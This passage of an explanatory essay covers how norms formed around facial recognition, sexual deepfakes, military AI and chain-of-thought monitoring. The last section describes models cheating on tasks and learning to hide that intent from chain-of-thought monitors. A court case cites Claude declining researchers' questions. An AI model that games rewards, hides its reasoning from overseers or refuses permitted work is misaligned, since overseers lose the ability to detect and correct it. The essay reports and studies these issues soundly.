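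Some of the local limits soon weakened. Virginia effectively banned local police from using facial recognition in 2021, then allowed it again, with conditions, a year later. New Orleans adopted a ban in December 2020 and loosened it in July 2022, when the city had one of the highest murder rates in the country. California let a three-year ban on facial recognition in body cameras expire. Police also found ways round the rules. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A greater sense of danger weakened the norm, as it did with landmines in the Baltic states.

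The European Union went further, but also made exceptions. Article 5 of its AI Act lists the practices that the law prohibits altogether, and its original eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Several concern faces. According to Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025), they cover:

- live identification of people in public spaces for law enforcement, with exceptions for specific threats such as terrorist attacks;
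- indiscriminate copying of faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, which is how Clearview made its product;
- software that detects emotions at work or in schools;
- software that infers political opinions or sexual orientation from a face.

Police may still run facial recognition on recorded footage, but the Act treats this as a "high-risk" use, which comes with extra duties.

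### A law against publishing fake nudes

A *deepfake* is an image, video or recording that AI has made or altered to show a real person doing something they did not do. Sexual deepfakes became popular in 2017, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). At first they took some skill to make, but now a user can upload an ordinary portrait of a clothed person to a *nudification* app and get back a realistic picture of that person naked. The first few pictures are often free, and Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026) describes a service that asks only for an email address.

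The United States legislated first against publication. The Take It Down Act, which Donald Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and had a year to set up a removal procedure. The House passed the Act by 409 votes to 2.

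Digital rights groups objected that people would use the 48-hour rule to get lawful material removed, because platforms would delete material before checking it. They criticized the removal process but did not defend the images. The Act also left toolmakers largely alone, since offering an app that digitally undresses people is not the same as publishing the images it makes.

### The Grok outcry

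Makers of nudification apps had mostly been obscure companies with little reputation to lose. In late December 2025, the same ability appeared on a major social network, X. Users could ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people in photographs, and it would post the results publicly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children. That number matches a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which extrapolated it from a sample of Grok's output over 11 days, so it is better treated as an estimate than as a minimum.

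X first limited Grok's image tool on the network to paying subscribers, so it was now charging for the feature people objected to. Less than a week later, in mid-January 2026, X said it would block everyone from using Grok there to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation. The European Commission opened its own later that month under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. In early February, Reuters reporters could still get Grok to produce sexualised images.

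The app stores were slower to act. American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok until the problem was fixed, but both apps stayed. In January the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, found about fifty nudification apps in each company's store, and the companies then removed some of them. Both companies' rules already prohibited this kind of sexual content. They enforced those rules against small developers after a journalist or a campaigner sent them a list, but not against a company as prominent as X.

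X had given regulators no warning in the three annual risk assessments it filed under the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission's investigation was still open in December 2026.

### The European ban on the tools

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, thought the Commission had lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem through the platforms. He told Entrevue that he therefore wanted to ban the underlying technology.

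The European Union adopted narrower rules than that. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds to Article 5 two prohibitions that have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. According to the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, companies may still develop the technical ability to produce such material.

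A company may not put a system on the European market if it is intended to make the forbidden material, as a nudification app is. Nor may it market a general image generator like Grok's if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such pictures from it without significant technical changes, and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct misuse. Suitable measures include removing such images from the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), an interpretation by the law firm William Fry, concludes that a company relying only on its terms of use would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate.

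The ban is more lenient on users. Organisations may not use AI for the purpose of making the forbidden material, but William Fry notes that private individuals acting for themselves are still mostly left to national criminal law.

The definition of intimate parts also excludes much of what caused the outrage. The recitals leave out realistic pictures of partly undressed people if no intimate parts are visible and nobody is engaged in sexual activity. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, fake pictures of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini were among the best-known Grok images. An AI system that made only such pictures would probably be legal under the new ban. X's promise of January 2026 covered bikinis, so it was broader on this point than the later law.

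The European Commission began enforcement on the day the ban took effect by asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. It sent these requests under the Digital Services Act, so they were not yet proceedings against a toolmaker under the new ban. For large companies, fines under the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

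A German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to a Politico report relayed by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the regulators meant to enforce the Act. One day is too early to judge a ban, but many of these sites operate from outside the EU and have no reputation to protect. Regulators may have more success with the app stores, search engines and payment companies that the sites depend on.

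### Why this stigma reached statute faster

How much faster lawmakers acted on sexual deepfakes than on facial recognition depends on the starting point. Sexual deepfakes had circulated for about eight years before the Take It Down Act, while San Francisco restricted facial recognition little more than a year after *Gender Shades*. The difference is clearer at national level. The United States has a criminal law on intimate deepfakes but still has no federal law specifically limiting police facial recognition. In Europe, lawmakers agreed on the nudification ban in May 2026, four months after the Grok outcry. The AI Act's limits on facial recognition, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, did not apply until 2025.

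Europe acted quickly partly through luck. A bill to simplify the AI Act was already before the Parliament when the Grok images appeared, and the Parliament added the ban to its version in March. American officials had a similar advantage with mirror bacteria.

Sexual deepfakes also have victims who can recognise themselves. Elliston Berry, a Texan who was 14 when a classmate circulated fake nudes of her, campaigned for the Take It Down Act. Many politicians are victims too, and a study cited by Entrevue linked fifty European parliamentarians to pornographic deepfakes. When police software searches people's faces, most of them never find out, and someone wrongly arrested may not learn that software was involved. But facial recognition also has named victims, such as Williams, and 28 members of Congress had learned from the ACLU's test that it could mistake them for suspects. Congress still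 passed no law on facial recognition, so identifiable victims are not enough to produce one.

The lack of defenders seems to matter more. Nobody with influence argued for a right to undress strangers in photos, and X changed its product even though it complained of censorship. Facial recognition has respectable advocates because it sometimes solves crimes. Amazon's moratorium made an exception for finding missing children. When murders rose in New Orleans, the police could argue that the ban hindered them, and enough of the city council agreed to relax it.

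Older law helped in both cases. Nearly every American state already punished people who shared real intimate photographs without consent, so legislators only had to extend the offence to fake ones. Facial recognition had fewer precedents, but Illinois had required companies since 2008 to get consent before collecting data on people's faces. Clearview had not changed course in response to disapproval, but after the ACLU sued it under the Illinois law, it agreed in a 2022 settlement to stop selling its database to most private businesses in the United States and to stop supplying Illinois police for five years.

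Governments also have little use for sexual deepfakes, whereas a ban on police facial recognition restricts their own work. Article 5 allows a fairly direct test of whether this difference matters, because the same institutions wrote all the bans. The ban on copying faces to build databases mainly affects companies and has no exception for the police, while the ban on live identification affects the police and has several exceptions. Even the new rule on child abuse material lets authorities generate it for criminal investigations where national law permits. The regulation that banned nudification apps also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including police searches of recorded footage, from August 2026 to December 2027.

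Legislators moved quickly against sexual deepfakes, which no government wanted, but hesitated over facial recognition, which their own police were using. These two cases cannot show whether strategic value or the presence of defenders explains the difference, since facial recognition has defenders largely because police find it valuable.

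## Military AI: company refusals and state declarations

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restricted sales of facial recognition to the police without much risk of retaliation. A national government can do more damage to a military supplier it is in dispute with. Google left a small Pentagon project in 2018 and suffered no penalty, but when Anthropic refused to allow two military uses of Claude in 2026, the US government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and every defence contractor.

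Governments have also made promises about military AI, mostly in declarations that no court can enforce. The United States and China have both said that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade without producing a binding rule.

### Google's weapons pledge

In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven, which used software to find vehicles, people and buildings in drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Google supplied some of the image recognition. When its staff found out in early 2018, several thousand signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to leave the project and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff it would let the contract lapse the following year.

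Days later Pichai published principles for the company's AI work. The applications Google said it would not pursue included weapons, other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms. It would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. Maven fell into a grey area because software that finds a lorry in a video doesn't itself injure anyone, but an air strike may follow.

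The pledge cost Google little money at first. Google told staff that Maven was worth about $9 million, although leaked emails suggested that executives hoped it would lead to much more work. That October, Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said the work might conflict with its principles, but also admitted that it lacked some necessary certifications, so it is hard to tell how much of the decision was restraint. Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir.

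On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list. In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape and that democracies should lead. They also wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security. Under the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but does not rule out any application.

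By then Google's rivals had already begun to allow military use of their models. OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic announced that it would supply Claude to them through Palantir. A company that refused military work alone was giving up contracts without preventing the work, and each company that abandoned its restrictions made the remaining pledges look odder. Google's employees had also lost much of their influence. In 2018 the company had given protesters most of what they asked for, but in April 2024 it dismissed about fifty people after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

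### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic was an enthusiastic defence supplier before it became an objector. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called it the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. (The Trump administration calls the defence department the Department of War.) The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) details what happened next, most of which is undisputed.

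The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. Anthropic could not enforce either prohibition, because it could not see what the department typed into Claude and could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it.

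In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. A better model could meet that objection, much as gene-editing startups hope to meet the condition "not until it is safe". On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. A more capable model would make that problem worse.

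The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, DW reported. If so, a written prohibition should not have constrained it. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" in every AI contract. That wording is a weak limit on autonomous weapons, because no American statute bans them. The Pentagon's own directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this need not mean that a person approves each strike, and the department can rewrite the directive. Anthropic wanted limits that would still apply if the policy changed, and Hegseth did not want any supplier to have such limits.

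Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it.

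On 26 February Amodei refused the Pentagon's demands. Anthropic said the latest contract wording had "made virtually no progress" on either use (Fortune, *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands*, 2026).

### What the government did

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to comply. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws.

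Officials did not consistently behave as if they feared sabotage. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote to him about the draft contract, "we are very close here". In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using.

More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic to ask how the measures affected them. The company told the court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, though a company suing over its losses has a reason to estimate them high. Still, Anthropic kept its two limits after the government had told it what the penalty would be. Its refusal is therefore much harder to dismiss as a gesture than those of IBM and Microsoft in 2020, when they had almost no police revenue to lose.

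Here the government stigmatized the company that held back, whereas stigma usually falls on whoever does the disputed thing. In the earlier game with two rivals, a penalty of 0.1 on racing made pausing easier to justify, and the same penalty on pausing makes it harder. A side would now have to put the loss from a catastrophe, C, at 3.0 rather than 2.33 to pause when its rival pauses, and at 3.62 rather than 2.83 to pause when its rival races. The game is about building dangerous systems, not selling existing ones, but in both cases a government that punishes refusal pushes companies away from restraint.

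A serious argument for the government's position is that in a democracy, elected leaders and the officers who answer to them decide how to fight, and Amodei was not elected. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Michael told the court that in one meeting Anthropic had suggested the department could call to ask for an exception to a red line. A commander would have good reason to dislike that arrangement. The argument justifies choosing another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but it does not obviously justify barring aircraft manufacturers from using Claude for unrelated work such as writing payroll software.

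### Rivals and their employees

Hegseth was right that he had other vendors. Common Dreams, citing The New York Times, reported that Elon Musk's xAI had already signed an agreement with the Pentagon and that Google was close to one. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

OpenAI presented its deal as a stricter version of what Anthropic had wanted. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, the company said the deal had more guardrails than any earlier classified deployment, asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk. OpenAI's three red lines were mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as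 social credit scoring.

The contract is weaker than the list suggests. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause that permits use for "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had rejected. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes the limit on autonomous weapons as applying where law or policy requires human control. The limit would therefore change if the Pentagon changed its policy. After public criticism, OpenAI amended the contract so that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

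However, OpenAI's terms look better than Anthropic's for checking compliance. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud rather than on the department's own devices, and operates software that screens how people use them. OpenAI says this lets it verify independently that nobody has crossed a red line. Anthropic's terms were stricter, but it had no way of knowing whether the department followed them. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that The Information obtained. He was not a neutral judge, and outsiders cannot inspect the system to check whether the safeguards work.

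Employees of rival companies supported Anthropic more openly than their employers did. Thirty-eight people from major AI companies told the California court that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in a personal capacity in the appeal court, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Unlike the Google staff who blocked an action by their own employer in 2018, these employees were defending a competitor's freedom to refuse in 2026, which may have been easier to sign but put less pressure on the companies that had not refused. Technology trade associations filed briefs too, and those representing government contractors said their members feared similar treatment.

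### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for publicly criticizing the Pentagon's position, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

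The appeal court in Washington, D.C. took the opposite view of the second law. In April it had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, citing an active military conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this law as requiring no hostile intent from the supplier. The majority thought it enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The government's evidence included an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and the California court found no sign that it was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. The dissenting judge thought the law did require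 malice.

The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic for what it said in public. The majority in Washington found that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Neither ruling gives much protection to a company considering a similar refusal. Lin protected Anthropic's right to explain its limits but said the department was free to choose another vendor. The Washington court treated the limits themselves as a lawful reason for exclusion. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do.

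In late November 2026 the designation that the Washington court had upheld was still in force, so the Pentagon could keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts, but Lin's injunction still blocked the wider measures. Anthropic had asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the judges to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases.

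### Human control of nuclear launch

Governments have found it easier to promise restraint with nuclear weapons. In June 2022 the British defence ministry said it would maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI. That summer Britain, France and the United States told a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon repeated the promise in its review of nuclear policy that October.

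China joined in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was narrower than the 2022 wording because it covered the decision itself but not the warnings and analysis that inform it. A government could honour it and still rely on an AI system to detect incoming missiles when the president has only minutes to decide.

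A month later the US Congress put a similar principle into the annual defence law, as a statement of policy. The nuclear powers have been less willing to let other countries help set the rule. Neither the United States nor Russia supported the resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command that the UN General Assembly adopted in late 2025. Russia had also made no equivalent promise when Biden and Xi made theirs. The United States and China could discuss the commitment in the AI dialogue they agreed to in September 2026.

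### The Political Declaration

In February 2023 the US State Department published a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. It calls on states to review their AI systems for compliance with international law, make them auditable, test them, reduce unintended bias, and keep appropriate levels of human judgement. Depp (2023), in *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral*, welcomed the declaration but noted that, embarrassingly, a document meant to build international consensus had only one signatory. Many other countries had signed a vaguer "Call to Action" at the conference where the US released the declaration.

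The State Department revised the text and relaunched it that November with several dozen endorsers. The revision left out the sentence about human control of nuclear weapons, which Depp considered particularly important. By late 2024 the declaration had 58 endorsers, mostly allies and partners of the United States. Neither Russia nor China had endorsed it.

Members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty, said the declaration fell "drastically short" of what most states in the UN talks had asked for. Charles Dunlap, a retired major general and military lawyer, argued that it went too far, because the United States should not accept limits that international law does not require and that could hamper its commanders.

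Depp answered Dunlap that effective weapons require these practices anyway, since an unpredictable weapon is no use to an army. This is a good defence of the declaration's contents, but it does little to show that the declaration restrains anyone, because a competent military gives up nothing by promising to test its weapons if it would test them regardless.

US support for such declarations did not last. The subsection on responsible AI in Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum was titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in Spain the following month endorsed a list of principles, and that the United States and China declined. About sixty countries, including the United States, had endorsed a similar document in Seoul in 2024.

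### The talks in Geneva

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons take the landmine ban as their model, but the official talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members, any one of which can block a decision. Its members banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies depended on them, and tightened the rules on mines in 1996. According to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), they have made no new law regulating weapons in the 30 years since.

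António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. At the convention's review conference that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating one within a year. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Delegates negotiated all night but could not overcome Russia's objections, and the session ended early on 21 November.

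The conference instead told a group of government experts "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument over the next two years. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Both descriptions are fair. The group's previous mandate was only to formulate elements of an instrument, so the members have at least agreed to write one. But because the group works by consensus, the states that blocked negotiations in 2026 can also block the result in 2028.

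### A step towards a treaty, or a substitute?

Depp thinks a widely supported declaration could become the blueprint for a treaty, and in the meantime can respond faster than a treaty to changes in the technology. Campaigners worry that governments will point to a declaration when asked for a law. Both sides can cite the same document, as with the anti-satellite pledge.

The endorsers' conduct since 2023 gives some support to each view. Austria, Belgium and Ireland endorsed the Political Declaration and still led the push for binding rules in Geneva, so endorsing it did not make them lose interest in a treaty. The United States wrote the declaration and opposed the proposal to negotiate a treaty. It had also resisted a ban before 2023, so the declaration probably didn't cause its opposition, but three years of supporting principles did not bring it closer to accepting binding rules. Governments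 seem to have used the declaration to pursue the policies they already favored.

Treaty supporters could also work through the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in one of its committees calling for negotiations. A willing majority could also negotiate outside the UN, as the landmine campaign's allies did. But the resulting treaty would not include some of the countries most likely to build the weapons.

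### Why the nuclear promise was easier

Leaders would gain very little by letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, and they would lose control of the most important decision they could make. Depp notes that no country has said it wants AI to have this power. Even in Perimeter, the system the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to retaliate if its leaders were killed, a small crew in a bunker had to take the final step. The promise therefore commits governments to keep doing what they already prefer.

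Autonomous weapons give armies an advantage. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can finish its attack without the link will hit targets that others miss. A defence ministry that gave up such weapons would lose this advantage immediately and could not be sure that its enemy had given them up too.

A rule requiring human control of conventional weapons would also be much harder to define than one for nuclear launches. Launching a nuclear missile is a clearly defined act, and only nine states can do it. Warships have carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles since around 1980, and few people want to ban those. A treaty would have to distinguish these guns from a drone that hunts soldiers, and specify how much a person must know about a target before their approval counts as human control.

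Governments can accept an unverifiable promise about nuclear launch because they see little reason for anyone to break it. Ease of verification does not explain why the promise spread, since an outsider cannot see the software inside another country's command system. It would be just as hard for an outsider to tell whether a drone had selected its own target.

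## Training on a model's chain of thought: a norm among AI researchers

Researchers at rival AI companies have come to share a rule that developers should not reward or punish a model for what it writes while working out an answer. No law requires this, and a company that broke the rule could easily keep quiet, because outsiders can't see how it trains its models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed breaking the rule, which both say was accidental.

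### Why developers leave the working alone

A *chain of thought* (CoT) is the reasoning an AI model writes before answering. Developers train models to reason this way largely through *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (often another AI model) scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. If the grader sees only the result, training doesn't reward the model for making its reasoning look respectable. Models that cheat on a task often state their intention in the chain of thought, where an automated monitor can detect it.

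If the grader also reads the model's chain of thought, it may mark down any attempt that contains a plan to cheat. The model can then avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing the plan down, and the grader may be unable to tell which it has done. In March 2025 OpenAI published an experiment in which researchers penalized a model in roughly this way. The model kept cheating but showed less sign of it in its chain of thought, so the penalty mostly made the cheating harder for the researchers to detect.

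Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why a model's chain of thought is informative. The first is that models learn from human writing and tend to think aloud even when they don't need to. The second is that any long series of steps has to go through the chain of thought. Nearly all leading models are *transformers*, which pass information upwards through a stack of layers, and a result from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones for more work only as written text. Neither reason guarantees that the text contains everything that matters, or that people will always be able to understand it.

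### A slogan and a position paper

In March 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, called training an AI with the techniques people use to inspect it "The Most Forbidden Technique". His version of the norm, quoted in *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique*, is to train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or on what an inspection of that method finds.

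Korbak and colleagues published their position paper in July. Of its 41 authors, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI (including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki), five at Anthropic, and one each at Meta and Amazon. All signed as individuals, and none listed xAI or a Chinese developer as an employer.

Their recommendations are much milder than the slogan. They asked developers to measure how easily monitors can read a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release the model. They accepted that a developer might reasonably supervise the chain of thought if this made a model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor. They also warned that a firm commitment not to do so could rule out better safety methods. They did not recommend showing the chain of thought to users, because a company whose customers can read it has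 a legal and reputational reason to train it to look safe.

The slogan is clearer, and clear rules spread better, according to Finnemore and Sikkink. But it also forbids some things that seem harmless. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, described rewarding its R1 model for keeping its chain of thought in one language, which made it easier for people to read.

OpenAI has stated the norm more explicitly than any other company. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The accompanying guidelines include keeping the model's reasoning hidden from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. OpenAI made broader statements about monitoring in *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied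 the release of GPT-6 Astra, and in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anthropic has shown its position mainly through its descriptions of its own breaches, which are collected in Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

| Who | Date | Wording or position |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at several developers, as individuals | July 2025 | Developers should "consider the impact of development decisions on CoT monitorability" |
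| Anthropic, as described by Redwood Research | By May 2026 | Reports showing graders the chain of thought as an accident |
| OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | "preserving CoT monitorability is a core goal of the research program" |
| OpenAI, as paraphrased by The Indian Express | 28 September 2026 | Automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning |
| OpenAI | 18 November 2026 | "We evaluate monitorability during training and before deployment" |

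Only the guideline of 28 September states the rule about graders. OpenAI calls its guidelines initial and expects to revise them. They say what developers should do, which is weaker than a promise about what OpenAI does. The other statements support the rule's purpose but don't specify what a company must not do. The eleven signatures from Google DeepMind also don't commit Google to anything.

### The breaches

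In Anthropic's first breach of the norm, graders saw the reasoning of Claude Opus 4. This seems to have happened because the company had unclear priorities about whether to avoid it, according to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. With Claude Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed the reasoning again, in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.

A separate, far larger error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought in Claude Mythos Preview's training to the reward system. The same error had already affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report on Mythos.

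Redwood thought Anthropic could have caught this error with little effort. Anyone who read 100 random samples of the graders' input could have expected to find the reasoning in about eight of them. Another test is to change only the reasoning in an attempt and see whether the score changes. Redwood estimated that noticing the error would have taken a few hours of work, and that a process to prevent most such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks, though it was speculating about what had happened inside the company. It was more worried about the future, when developers will leave much of this work to AI systems that may overlook such mistakes or even want them.

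The same article praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning away from graders. But in May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had built a system to detect when graders were shown this reasoning, scanned its past training runs, and found cases where it had happened. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts.

OpenAI argued that this had probably done little harm. Its graders gave similar scores whether or not they could see the reasoning, and its measure of how easy the models were to monitor stayed fairly constant. It also reran the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure. It did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

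Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* concludes that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern about releasing the affected models. The rest is hard to remove because the training runs are so large that an effect on the graders too small to measure could still teach a model to leave something important out of its chain of thought. Redwood guessed that there was about a 3% chance that this had stopped the models from mentioning goals that would have alarmed their developers. Outsiders could not rule this out without knowing how much reinforcement learning OpenAI does, which is a commercial secret. OpenAI had shown Redwood a draft of its report and added information that Redwood said was missing, but Redwood noted that the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing it selectively.

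### What disclosure does to the norm

By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, these reports are good evidence that the norm exists. Neither company defended showing graders the reasoning, and OpenAI searched for breaches that no outsider could have found. Disclosure also lets other people correct their work. *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* now opens with an update in which its author suspects that most of the results came from models whose developers had accidentally trained on the models' reasoning.

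If critics treated companies that disclose a breach as harshly as those that hide one, companies would have less reason to look for breaches. Redwood has criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for their mistakes but thanked both for reporting them. But a critical article is a small penalty, and each admission makes the next less remarkable, much as the first five withdrawals from the landmine treaty made a sixth easier. For example, Redwood's review of OpenAI mentions Anthropic's breach in brackets, as context.

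Whether disclosure strengthens the norm depends on what the company does next. When Anthropic reported the small error in Opus 4.6, the same model already contained the much larger one, and Anthropic evidently had not searched thoroughly enough to find it. In its defence, its safety case for these models did not rely much on reading their reasoning, so protecting that reasoning was not a priority. OpenAI's disclosure came with a detection system that should catch a repeat. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI also agreed in November 2026 to let outside assessors examine its training incentives. Its disclosure probably did more for the norm because the company also made another breach less likely.

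### Cheaper models with less readable reasoning

Companies have little to gain from breaking the rule against showing a model's reasoning to graders. A developer might want to reward shorter reasoning, which costs less to produce, or reasoning that it could show to customers without embarrassment. Companies stand to gain much more money from designs that need less written reasoning, and they can adopt these without breaking the rule.

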